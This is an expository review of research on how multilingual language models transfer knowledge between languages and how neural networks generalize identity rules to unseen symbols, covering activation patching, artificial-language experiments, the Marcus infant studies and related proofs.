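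In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) divided the similarity between the English and foreign versions of a task by a baseline, the similarity between different tasks in the same foreign language. They also tested models on questions about English passages, asked in English or one of 11 other languages. After pretraining alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 with English questions but only 49 with foreign ones. After Meta trained it further to follow instructions, it scored 78 and 72. The researchers argue that pretraining had already taught the model to convert questions into a common form, and that the further training taught it to use this form to find the answer. On this account, similarity between languages makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

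### Moving vectors between languages

Changing hidden states while a model is running tests more directly whether their similarity enables the model to transfer answers between languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the hidden states of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They approximated the model's internal activity with millions of features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. Then they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three languages.

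Each part of the task could be changed separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. A third set of features controlled the language of the answer. The first swap needed activations about four times the normal level, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

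These swaps show that the model uses the common features, but not that it has an abstract rule for opposites. It may have learned separately that the opposite of "small" is "large" and that the opposite of "hot" is "cold". If "petit" activates the same features as "small", the model can then answer in French without such a rule. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their examples are successes, and that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

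The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers and small at the beginning and end of the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a preliminary finding that this overlap grows as a text continues. The last sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph shared more features than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated texts shared fewer features than their first sentences. A token's input embedding is the same at the end of a paragraph as at the beginning, so most of this similarity must arise as the model processes the context.

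In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They had EuroLLM-1.7B translate single words and averaged its hidden states for "mill" over several language pairs, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. They then inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", it has used a vector from other languages to produce a French word.

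For most language pairs, this worked at least as often as an ordinary translation of "mill" would have. It also worked early in pretraining, so the common representation emerged before the end. Among English, Chinese and Russian as output languages, results were best for English and worst for Russian. Körner and colleagues also read the answers and found that some of the improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over languages favours the lawyer because the other languages don't share the ambiguity. For grammar, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that changes to a model's processing of a construction carry over between languages more than control changes do.

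All these models were trained on several languages at once. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, instead used separate models, each trained on only one language. A sentence and its translation have unrelated vectors in two such models, and searching for the nearest vector found the right translation only 0.2 per cent of the time. Fitting a single rotation for each pair of languages on several thousand translated sentences raised this to 88.7 per cent, which shows that the models had arranged sentences in much the same way but along different axes.

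This makes it possible to keep the information the same and change only how well it matches the receiving model. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a prompt about the capital of country A and the German model a prompt about the capital of country B. They then replaced the German model's hidden states for B with the English model's hidden states for A, and checked whether A's capital became more probable. They repeated this with French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models.

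With rotated vectors, the probability rose in 66 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the language. It rose in 76 to 98 per cent of cases with the receiving model's own vectors, which served as an upper bound, and in about 50 per cent with random vectors. Unrotated English vectors did worse than random ones, although they contained the same information about the country as the rotated vectors and were the same distances apart. The receiving model's response therefore depended on whether the vectors matched its own.

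The criterion is lenient because the capital's probability only had to rise, even if the capital did not become the top answer. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, to give the clearest separation from the controls. In a further English–German test, they fixed the layer in advance and tried seven kinds of fact. The rotated vectors beat random ones on all seven, and clearly on the four with the most examples. However, the German model had already learned the capitals in its own training, so the English vectors only had to select an answer, not enable the model to do a new task.

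## Artificial languages: when similar representations bring transfer and when they do not

English and Japanese differ in script, vocabulary, word order, grammar and the topics people write about. If a model transfers poorly between them, any of these differences could be the cause, and the same difference could also explain why the model's representations of the two languages are poorly aligned. With an artificial language, researchers can change one property and keep the rest the same.

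*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) describes two ways to make an artificial language. Researchers can apply rules to a real collection of text, which preserves much of the richness of natural language but also keeps its irregularities and adds any errors the rules introduce. They can also write a grammar and generate text from it, which gives them more control but may leave out much of what real languages contain.

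### Changing the script, the word order or both

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, took the first approach. They started from English, French, Hindi and Arabic and derived new languages with four transformations:

- *Transliteration* replaces every token with a new symbol, so the two languages have no ordinary tokens in common.
- *Inversion* reverses the order of the tokens in each sentence.
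- *Permutation* shuffles the tokens at random.
- *Syntax* rearranges the words around nouns and verbs to fit another language's grammar, so that "Sara ate apples" may become "Sara apples ate".

For each of the 16 pairs, they trained a transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and a transformed copy of the same text. They then fine-tuned it on a task in the original language and tested it in the derived one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it directly in the derived language. The difference between the two scores measures how far transfer falls short of direct fine-tuning.

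Transliteration cost almost nothing. Averaged over the four languages, the loss was 1.0 point on inference (the XNLI task), 1.9 on finding names and 0.4 on labelling parts of speech. Shared words are therefore unnecessary if everything else about two languages is the same. Combining a new script with a new word order was much more damaging, as these zero-shot scores for English show:

| Change to English | Inference | Names | Parts of speech |
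|---|---|---|---|
| New script | 74.1 | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Reversed order | 73.2 | 39.8 | 94.4 |
| Both | 55.7 | 32.5 | 52.2 |

When only the order changes, "cat" is the same token in both languages and has the same input embedding. When the script changes too, the model has to learn from the surrounding words that a new symbol corresponds to "cat", and reversing the order makes these contexts harder to match between the languages.

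In the middle row, all the input embeddings are identical in the two languages, yet the score for finding names fell by 44.5 points. In Hindi, reversal alone lowered the part-of-speech score to 19.0. Even identical input embeddings are therefore not enough for good transfer when a task also depends on order.

### How strong is the correlation?

Deshpande and colleagues measured alignment by taking each token of the original language and searching for the nearest input embedding in the derived language. Alignment is the percentage of tokens for which this search finds the counterpart. Its rank correlation with successful transfer was 0.94 for inference, 0.93 for names and 0.89 for parts of speech.

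These figures rest on very few cases. The raw scores in the paper cover six language pairs, all derived from English, and give slightly lower correlations of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.83. All six involve a new script:

| Pair | Alignment (%) | Loss, inference | Loss, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences | 90.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Altered syntax | 57.3 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Different Wikipedia text | 43.0 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
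| Wikipedia and web text | 11.8 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Reversed order | 0.16 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| Shuffled order | 0.01 | 27.7 | 59.0 |

Most of the pattern comes from the last two rows, where both alignment and transfer collapsed. In one of the other four, alignment was only 11.8 per cent, yet the model labelled parts of speech almost as well as with direct training. One reason may be that the measure is strict, since it counts a counterpart ranked second among tens of thousands of tokens as a failure. Later layers may also make up for dissimilar input embeddings.

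The correlation doesn't show that alignment causes transfer either. The researchers changed the languages and only measured alignment, so reversing the word order could have harmed alignment and transfer separately.

### Pulling the embeddings together

A follow-up changed the alignment itself. Tang, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2022), in *ALIGN-MLM*, used the same kind of derived languages and added a term to the training objective that rewards similar input embeddings for translations:

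loss = usual loss − α × average cosine between dictionary pairs

The number α sets the weight of the extra term. The dictionary covered only a quarter of the tokens. On English with both a new script and reversed order, this model scored 92.0 for parts of speech, 3.0 points below direct training. A model that used the same dictionary to translate some of the words it had to predict scored 76.0, and one that learned from translated sentences scored 61.8. Since the model that scored 76.0 had the same dictionary, the gain over it must come from how the training used the dictionary.

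This comes close to testing for an associative mechanism, because it changes the embeddings directly. But the benefit was much smaller on the other tasks. Compared with the model that learned from translated sentences, the score rose from 60.7 to 64.5 for names and from 67.2 to 68.8 for inference, and the score for names was still 15.5 points lower than with direct training. A word's part of speech depends largely on the word itself, so a similar input embedding can provide most of the answer.

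The researchers applied the extra term throughout pretraining, so it is unclear how the term worked. Similar embeddings may have directly transferred the labels from one language to the other, or they may have led the later layers to process both languages the same way.

### Identical languages that stay apart

Alignment does not always arise by itself, even between languages with the same structure. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) duplicated the English vocabulary and wrote each training text in either the original tokens or their clones. When they used both versions equally often, the embeddings of a token and its clone had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02. The model also predicted text worse than one trained on half as much text in a single version.

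With 90 per cent of the text in one version and 10 per cent in the other, the cosine rose to 0.28. The model now predicted the rarer version about as well as a single-language model trained on twice as much text in that version. After fine-tuning in the common version, it also did better on tasks in the rarer version.

Schäfer and colleagues also compared the gradients for the same text in the two versions. Their average cosine was 0.07 with equal shares and 0.53 with unequal shares. Because K in the update formula depends on dot products between gradients, learning from one version helped little with the other in the balanced model.

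Here the researchers varied the proportions, and similarity and transfer rose together. With real English and French, the rarer language also benefited from unequal shares, but its hidden states did not become more similar to those of the other language, so better transfer can have other causes. It is unclear why balanced training left the representations of these clones so dissimilar when Deshpande and colleagues obtained good alignment with equal shares. They trained their model to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and in most of their experiments they trained it on the same sentences in both languages.

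### One board game in several languages

Derived languages still leave it uncertain what the hidden states represent. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) avoided this difficulty by using the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's pieces. The transformers read a list of moves and predicted a legal next move. Each "language" had its own tokens for the squares, but the rules and board positions were the same.

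To measure alignment, they trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from hidden states. They used games in one language to train it to tell whether each square was empty, black or white from layer six of the model's eight. They then tested the probe on games in the other language without further training. The probe can succeed there only if the model represents the board in the same way in both languages.

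When both languages were "atomic", with one token per move, and shared no tokens, the probe identified 53 per cent of squares correctly in the second language. This rose to 82 per cent when one move had the same token in both languages, and to 97 per cent with two or four such anchors, about as high as within a single language. When the second language used one to three tokens per move, or gave the row and column separately, the probe reached 97 per cent only with four anchors.

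A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Hua and colleagues also edited the hidden states to represent a different board. In an aligned model, the predicted moves matched the edited board with an average error of 0.19 when the edit used the language's own probe and 0.20 when it used the other language's probe. Without an edit, the error was 2.68. The model therefore used a common representation of the board to predict moves in both languages.

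### Why that was not enough

Hua and colleagues tested transfer with models pretrained only on games that opened with the same three moves, which left the models room to improve. They then fine-tuned the models in one language on games with varied openings. With eight anchor tokens, the two languages' representations were well aligned, but accuracy improved only in the fine-tuned language and declined in the other.

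The researchers then trained models to read either language but answer in a shared third vocabulary. Fine-tuning in one language now also improved performance in the other. When both languages were atomic, the gains were equal. In the other pairs, the language that was not fine-tuned gained somewhat less. The same held with four languages.

The last step of the network suggests why the outputs mattered. Suppose a board position has the same hidden state h in both languages, and the right move has the output vector u₁ in the first language and u₂ in the second. Its two scores are u₁ · h and u₂ · h. If the first is too low by an error d, one training step on the output vector gives

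new u₁ = u₁ + r d h,

which raises the first score by r × d × (h · h). The second score stays the same, because the step did not change u₂. If the two languages use one common token for the move, there is only one output vector and the gain applies to both.

This calculation leaves out the earlier layers, which fine-tuning also changes and which both languages use. Improvements there could have transferred, but in this experiment they evidently didn't make up for the separate outputs.

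Similar hidden states are therefore not enough for transfer. The network must also be able to give the same answer for both inputs. Most of the tasks used to test multilingual BERT meet this condition because their labels, such as "noun" or "contradiction", are the same whether the text is English or German. But in mOthello, each language needed its own answers.

### Facts with separate answers

*PreAlign* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast within a single model, a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of a cloned English. After fine-tuning on English inference examples, the model scored 79.8 per cent in English and 74.9 per cent in the clone. But when it learned invented facts from English text and had to pick the true statement out of four in the clone, it scored 26.5 per cent, close to guessing.

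The inference task has the same three possible answers in both languages. For a fact about a person, both the name and the answer have different tokens in the clone, so the model has to recognize the person and also assign higher probability to a different set of output tokens.

Before the main pretraining, Li and colleagues then trained a model to give each word and its counterpart in the clone language similar vectors at every layer, as well as similar input embeddings and output vectors. During pretraining, they replaced 5 per cent of input words with their counterparts to maintain the alignment. Accuracy in the clone language rose to 90.3 per cent on facts and 79.3 per cent on inference. Without the replacements, accuracy on facts was still 85.7 per cent.

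This experiment manipulates similarity directly, but at so many points that we cannot tell which ones matter. Timing also made a large difference. When the researchers aligned the vectors only after pretraining, accuracy on facts was 28.4 per cent. Late alignment may not undo the separate ways a network has already learned to process two languages. It did help multilingual BERT in Cao and colleagues' experiment, but on a task with shared labels.

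### When a model keeps two languages separate

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied facts whose answers were the same tokens in two languages. Their small transformers, most with about 2 million parameters, learned where and when invented people were born and died. In English and Spanish, one such fact would be "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin". The experiment replaced connecting words like "was born in" and "nació en" with random tokens, different for each language, but kept the names, cities and years the same.

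Some facts appeared in both languages during training and others in only one. All the models recalled more than 99 per cent of facts in the language they had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

The researchers compared this with a language unification score, which they calculated from facts that the model had seen in both languages:

unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

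X and Y are the sets of hidden states for one fact in the two languages, taken at the token just before the answer and combined over all layers. Sim is the average cosine similarity. If sentences that state the same fact have an average cosine of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 between languages, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language affects the hidden states no more than rewording the sentence does.

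The correlation between this score and recall in the other language was 0.97 across trained models, or 0.94 when the researchers computed the score from gradients instead of hidden states. Models that had seen more facts in both languages tended to have both higher scores and better recall. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the facts. An untrained model scores about 1 because it does not yet distinguish the languages, so Blum and colleagues multiplied the score by accuracy within the language when choosing among stages of training.

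They then manipulated two properties of the training data that might cause a model to separate the languages:

- *Informativeness* is how much the language helps to predict the answer. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often, recognizing Spanish is a useful shortcut before the model has learned the facts. The researchers added the same number of new examples in two ways, either evening out how often each answer occurred in the two languages or increasing the existing differences. Recall in the other language was consistently worse when they increased the differences.
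- *Extractability* is how easily the model can recognize the language. The researchers gave a model the text letter by letter, with both languages in lower case, and compared it with a model that received one language in capitals. The examples were otherwise the same, but recall in the other language was better when both were in lower case.

These interventions show that the training data affect transfer, and the hidden states fit the proposed explanation. Early in training, the models that transferred poorly grouped sentences by language instead of by fact. But the researchers did not change the hidden states of a trained model to see whether recall also changed.

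The result is compatible with mOthello because the names and answers had the same tokens in both languages. Once a model represented a fact similarly in both, its existing output vectors could supply the answer. Blum and colleagues suggest another reading of PreAlign, in which giving words and their clones similar embeddings makes the language harder to recognize, so the model has less opportunity to separate them.

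### Which similarity, and in which layer?

The experiments use "alignment" to mean different things. Deshpande and colleagues compared input embeddings, Hua and colleagues compared a late layer, and Blum and colleagues combined all layers at the point where the network has to answer. A similarity score can also miss differences that affect the network's behavior, such as the rotation that Zhou and colleagues had to correct for.

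*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied larger models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Transfer between languages correlated much more strongly with the similarity of the models' last-layer hidden states than with the linguistic similarity of the languages. The study measured hidden-state similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of vectors are arranged and gives the same result if one set is rotated. The measured similarity can therefore be high even when a readout trained on one language would fail on the other. The study also did not change the similarity to see whether transfer changed with it.

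Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did intervene on a model trained on natural languages. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters, and aligned it on four language pairs with different combinations of training objectives. Then they fine-tuned it on English and tested it in nine languages.

With the network frozen and only a linear readout trained to classify sentences, the original model scored 72 per cent. Aligning whole sentences raised this by 10 to 15 points, while aligning only individual tokens lowered it by 6 to 20. The readout worked on vectors for whole sentences, so similarity between tokens was the wrong kind of similarity for this task.

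When they fine-tuned all the layers, the original model already reached 88 per cent, and sentence alignment changed this by at most about a point. On parts of speech, the changes after full fine-tuning ranged from a 3-point loss to a 4-point gain. A frozen network keeps the similarity that alignment created, whereas fine-tuning every layer can undo it or make it unnecessary.

Veitsman and colleagues also compared the gradients of the alignment objective with those of each task. The gradients for sentence classification pointed partly in the same direction as the alignment gradients, but those for parts of speech were often nearly perpendicular or opposed to them. Training on parts of speech therefore tended to need different changes to the network from those that had aligned the languages.

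## Why some networks cannot tell equal from unequal symbols they have not seen

A network can reuse what it learned about "cat" for "Katze" if the two words have similar vectors. But whether two words are the same depends on both of them, so neither word's vector contains that information by itself. In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues used patterns based on sameness to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. They concluded that infants can and that a popular class of neural networks can't.

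### The infant experiments

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design. Infants listened to two minutes of synthesized syllables in groups of three. Some heard only the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and the others only ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test used new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test sequence kept repeating while the infant looked towards a flashing light, so looking time measured interest. Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar pattern, and the average difference was 40 per cent.

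New syllables can still resemble old ones. The consonants in both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" are voiced, unvoiced and voiced, so an infant could have learned this sequence instead of the pattern. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose training syllables that all began with voiced consonants, so that infants could not learn from them how voiced and unvoiced consonants follow each other. They controlled the other phonetic features in the same way. Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. A third experiment compared AAB with ABB, because an infant could tell ABB from ABA just by noticing an immediate repetition. This time all 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern.

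Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants use rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", where an item can be any syllable. The networks they trained on the same patterns did not generalize to new syllables. If each syllable has its own input unit, the unit for a new syllable such as "wo" is zero throughout training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from that unit stay at their random starting values.

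Defenders of neural networks replied by changing the network's inputs or what it had learned beforehand. Mitchell and Bowers summarize several of these replies in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. Some researchers represented syllables by their sounds, and others pretrained the network to reflect what infants already know. In both cases, new syllables share features with old ones, so they use weights that training has already adjusted. McClelland and Plaut criticized Marcus's conclusions but agreed that networks generalize through overlapping patterns of activity.

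The evidence from infants has since weakened. A meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (2022) repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants, and found no difference in looking time. Visser and colleagues then tested infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, using new recordings suited to many languages. Among the 650 infants in the main analysis, looking times did not differ significantly between the two patterns, and the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

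Infants might learn a pattern without looking longer when it changes, so these results don't prove that infants lack the ability. But the original experiments are no longer good evidence that they have it. The claim about networks doesn't depend on the infant experiments, and it has been proved for some networks.

### A proof that YY and YZ get the same rating

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, formalized the argument about unseen words as a theorem. Their example is again a language of doubled letters, with AA as a good word and AG as a bad one. The learner must rate YY and YZ without having seen Y or Z.

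Let D be the training data, a list of words with their ratings. Let L(D, x) be the rating that a learning algorithm gives to the word x after training on D. Finally, let τ be a transformation that turns words into other words. Applied to D, it transforms every word but leaves the ratings as they are. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The transformation leaves the data unchanged: τ(D) = D.
2. The algorithm gives the same rating if we transform both the training words and the test word: L(τ(D), τ(x)) = L(D, x).

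It follows that the trained model gives x and τ(x) the same rating. The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(x)) = L(τ(D), τ(x)) = L(D, x).

The first step replaces D with τ(D), which is the same data by the first assumption. The second step is the second assumption.

In the letter example, τ swaps Y and Z in the second position and changes nothing else. It turns YY into YZ but leaves words such as AA and AG unchanged. No training word contains Y or Z, so τ leaves the training data unchanged and the first assumption holds. If the second holds too, the learner gives YY and YZ the same rating and can't be right about both. A single training word such as AY would break the first assumption, because τ would turn it into AZ, which is not in the data.

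A learner that compares the two letters breaks the second assumption, because it rates YY as good and YZ as bad even though τ turns one into the other and leaves the training data unchanged. The theorem therefore applies only to learners that treat the second letter independently enough that swapping its identity does not affect their ratings.

### When a network meets the second assumption

Whether a network is such a learner depends on the vectors that represent the letters. Suppose the input x is the first letter's vector followed by the second letter's vector, and the first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix C. If the vectors of Y and Z have the same length, reflection in a mirror halfway between them swaps the two. This reflection leaves another letter's vector unchanged exactly when that vector has the same dot product with Y as with Z. If this is true of every training letter, reflecting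 the second half of the input has the same effect as τ.

Call this reflection T. Reflecting twice restores the original vector, so

(CT)(Tx) = Cx.

A network with first-layer weights CT therefore responds to the reflected word exactly as a network with weights C responds to the original. Later layers receive only the result of multiplying the word by these weights, so adding layers makes no difference. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this correspondence at every step. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, C and CT are equally likely starting points.

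The second assumption then holds on average over many training runs, because any one run is as likely to rate YY above YZ as below it.

### Three codes for the letters

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with one, two and three hidden layers. They trained the networks on the 24 doubled letters from AA to XX and 48 unequal pairs, withholding Y and Z. Each letter was a list of 26 numbers in one of three codes. They repeated the experiment 40 times for each code and network, each time with new training pairs, starting weights and random codes.

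| Code | Vector of one letter | Dot product of two different letters | YY rated above YZ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | One 1 and 25 zeros | 0 | No |
| Random orthogonal | 26 random numbers | 0 | No |
| Three active bits | Three 1s and 23 zeros | 0, 1 or 2 | Yes, on average |

The networks learned the training words almost perfectly with all three codes. With the one-hot and random orthogonal codes, their ratings of new words showed no discernible pattern. With three active bits, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but the averages did not reach the correct values of 1 for YY and ZZ and 0 for YZ and ZY.

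Tupper and Shahriari had found a similar failure in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* With one-hot codes and one hidden layer, the average rating was close to 1 for AA but only about 0.3 for YY and ZZ. Other new words received ratings between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding layers or making them larger did not help.

In the one-hot code, the input units for Y and Z are always zero during training, so their weights never change, whereas in the random orthogonal code almost every component of every letter's vector is nonzero, so training changes all the weights. The networks still failed with the random orthogonal code because the vectors for Y and Z were perpendicular to those of all the training letters. When two vectors are perpendicular, as with "cat" and "Stein", training on one leaves the first layer's response to the other unchanged, even if it changes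 every individual weight.

The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, but these networks were trained with Adam, a common variant, so the failure is not limited to the exact conditions of the proof.

### Why shared components help

In the code with three active bits, different letters can have a 1 in the same place. Suppose Y has its 1s in places 1, 2 and 3, Z has them in places 4, 5 and 6, and A has them in places 1, 7 and 8. Then

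A · Y = 1 and A · Z = 0.

Reflections and rotations preserve dot products, so none of them can now swap Y and Z while leaving A in place, and the proof no longer applies.

Training on AA can also help the network with YY. The network can learn that a 1 in the first place of both letters is a sign of a good word, a property that YY has and YZ lacks. On average, each place contains a 1 for almost three of the 24 training letters, so most of the places that contain a 1 in Y will also contain a 1 in at least one training letter.

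Brugiapaglia and colleagues report that Prickett, Traylor and Pater found a similar limit in 2019. The network in that study learned ABB patterns from syllables represented by the features of their sounds. It generalized partly to new syllables and new sounds, but not to new feature values. A new sound can be a new combination of familiar features, but a new feature value activates an input that was always zero during training.

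The partial success with Y and Z looks associative because it depends on components that these letters share with letters from training. Unlike the transfer between "cat" and "Katze", it doesn't require Y to be close to any one letter, because Y can share one component with A, another with G and a third with L.

### Comparing vectors component by component

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a network might detect equal symbols without an abstract rule by comparing the components of their embeddings. In their example, two symbols have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). To compare either symbol with itself, the network compares 0 with 0 and 1 with 1. The order differs between the symbols, but the comparisons are the same, so training on the first symbol might prepare the network for the second.

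For this to work, the network needs particular weights. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, give a suitable set. If the two input vectors are a and b, one hidden unit calculates a₁ − b₁ and another calculates b₁ − a₁. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative, so together they give the size of the difference. Two more units do the same for the second component. Adding up the four outputs gives

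total difference = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|.

The total is 0 when either symbol is compared with itself and 2 when the symbols differ, so the network can answer "equal" whenever the total is below some threshold. This requires that, in each of these units, the weight on each component of a is exactly the negative of the weight on the same component of b.

Now suppose that the first component was zero in every training symbol, as it is in (0, 1). Training can produce the right weights for the second component but cannot change those for the first. If one of the units for the first component started with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, then comparing (1, 0) with itself makes this unit output

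0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

instead of 0. The network may then report that the symbol differs from itself. It has practised comparing 1 with 1, but only in the second component, which uses different weights.

The proposal therefore requires the right weights for every component as well as a common range of values. The network could learn these weights if the training symbols vary enough. Alternatively, the architecture could force all components to use the same weights, or earlier training could already have set the right ones.

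The last possibility matters for T5 because it was pretrained. The invariance theorem for networks assumes random starting weights, so it can't be used to predict whether T5 can compare k with itself after training on a to j. Embeddings with nonzero values in every component would not be enough to make this possible, as the random orthogonal code shows. If the embedding of k were perpendicular to those of the ten training letters, training the first layer on these letters would not directly improve its response to k. Either the embeddings overlap in a useful way, or T5 learned to compare symbols before fine-tuning.

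### Learning equality from random vectors

Geiger and colleagues argue that earlier networks failed because of how researchers had represented the inputs. One-hot codes give each object its own component, and other codes give each property its own component. When a new object or property appears, the network has to use untrained weights. Geiger and colleagues instead used random vectors, in which every component is active for every object.

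In their first experiment, a network with one hidden layer judged whether two vectors of ten random numbers were equal. None of the test vectors had appeared in training. The network did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Adjusting the vectors beforehand through training on other properties made learning faster but was not necessary.

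This result differs from the failure of the random orthogonal code, which also used random vectors, because the training vectors covered more of the space. Brugiapaglia and colleagues used 24 perpendicular vectors in 26 dimensions, which left the directions of Y and Z uncovered. Geiger and colleagues kept supplying new vectors in a space of only ten dimensions. Ten vectors span such a space if none of them is a combination of the others, and then the identity is the only linear transformation that leaves all ten unchanged. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails, and every new vector is a combination of training vectors.

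It is less clear what the network learned. It could have learned an abstract rule, such as subtracting one vector from the other and checking for zero, which does not depend on any particular symbol. But it could also have learned to answer "equal" in the region of the input space where the two halves nearly match. Because the test vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors, the network would succeed either way. The two methods could give different answers for much larger vectors, where subtraction would still work but the learned region may have the wrong shape. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the network may only have learned "how to simulate that relation".

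They also prove that a network of this kind cannot correctly judge equality for all possible vectors. Its outputs change continuously with its inputs, so if it confidently judges a vector equal to itself, it must give the same answer when one copy changes by a tiny amount. It can still be perfectly accurate on a finite vocabulary if the changes it misses are smaller than the smallest difference between two symbols' embeddings. But symbols with very similar embeddings are the hardest to tell apart.

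A second experiment used Marcus's ABA pattern. The network was trained only on correct sequences made from 20 items, then had to continue sequences that began with new items. A standard output layer would never have learned to produce the new items, a problem similar to that of the separate output tokens in mOthello. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network output a vector and took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. The network succeeded, but needed tens of thousands of training examples. The item vectors had only two components, so the 20 training items covered the space fairly densely.

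For a harder test, the researchers reused a network that had learned only simple equality. Given two pairs, it had to decide whether they were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. The network first compared the items within each pair, then used the same weights to compare the two resulting hidden vectors. It did better than chance before any training on this task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. The hidden vectors were not among its original training inputs, so closeness to those inputs is a less obvious explanation for its success. However, the researchers had arranged the three comparisons by hand.

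### Sharing weights instead of components

*Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that standard networks consistently failed to learn a suitable internal representation for identity rules, so it builds one into the network. Mitchell and Bowers instead use convolutional networks, a common type that applies the same weights at many places in the input. This lets a network recognize a dog in one corner of an image after seeing one in another.

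The first task was to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training data contained the 16 even numbers, which all end in 0, and the test contained the 16 odd ones. People typically copy the odd numbers without difficulty. An ordinary network got only 12 per cent of them right, because the last input had always been zero in training. A convolutional network got them all right, because it used the same weights for every digit, so what it learned from the first four also applied to the fifth.

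The second task was to distinguish ABA from ABB, with one-hot codes for the words. Mitchell and Bowers gave each word three inputs marking where it occurs in the sequence. In "wo fe wo", for example, "wo" has the inputs (1, 0, 1) and "fe" has (0, 1, 0). In "wo fe fe", "fe" has (0, 1, 1). The network applied the same weights to every word's three inputs and took the strongest response. It could therefore learn that (1, 0, 1) means ABA and (0, 1, 1) means ABB, whichever word produced the pattern.

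Over 100 runs, this network on average classified all the sequences of new words correctly. The same network without shared weights got 45 per cent right, about what guessing would give. The test had only four sequences, but the explanation applies to any other new word.

The invariance theorem doesn't rule out this success, because sharing weights across words breaks its second assumption. If we adapt the network to two-letter words, Y has the inputs (1, 1) in YY. Swapping only the second letter for Z gives YZ, where Y has (1, 0) and Z has (0, 1), and the network can distinguish these patterns. Replacing a letter everywhere, as in turning YY into ZZ, doesn't change the network's answer, and these two words should get the same rating.

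Similarity between words cannot explain the result either, since all one-hot vectors are equally dissimilar. No weight belongs to a particular word, so the learned rule is abstract in Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' sense. However, Mitchell and Bowers note that their network repeats a version of the rule for every word, whereas a rule with variables can be stated once.

Mitchell and Bowers worked out which word substitutions should leave the answer unchanged and built this into the architecture. The network therefore didn't have to discover that all words should be treated alike, and only had to learn the patterns that distinguish ABA from ABB. Transformers also use the same weights at every position in a text, but each token still has its own embedding.

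## How attention compares tokens without having learned their identities

Every copy of a token enters a transformer with the same input embedding, so two occurrences of "wo" in a text have equal input embeddings even if "wo" never occurred in training. Attention can compare them because it takes dot products between vectors computed from the tokens of the text. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proved that a simplified transformer can therefore learn rules about sameness and apply them to unseen symbols.

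### Template tasks

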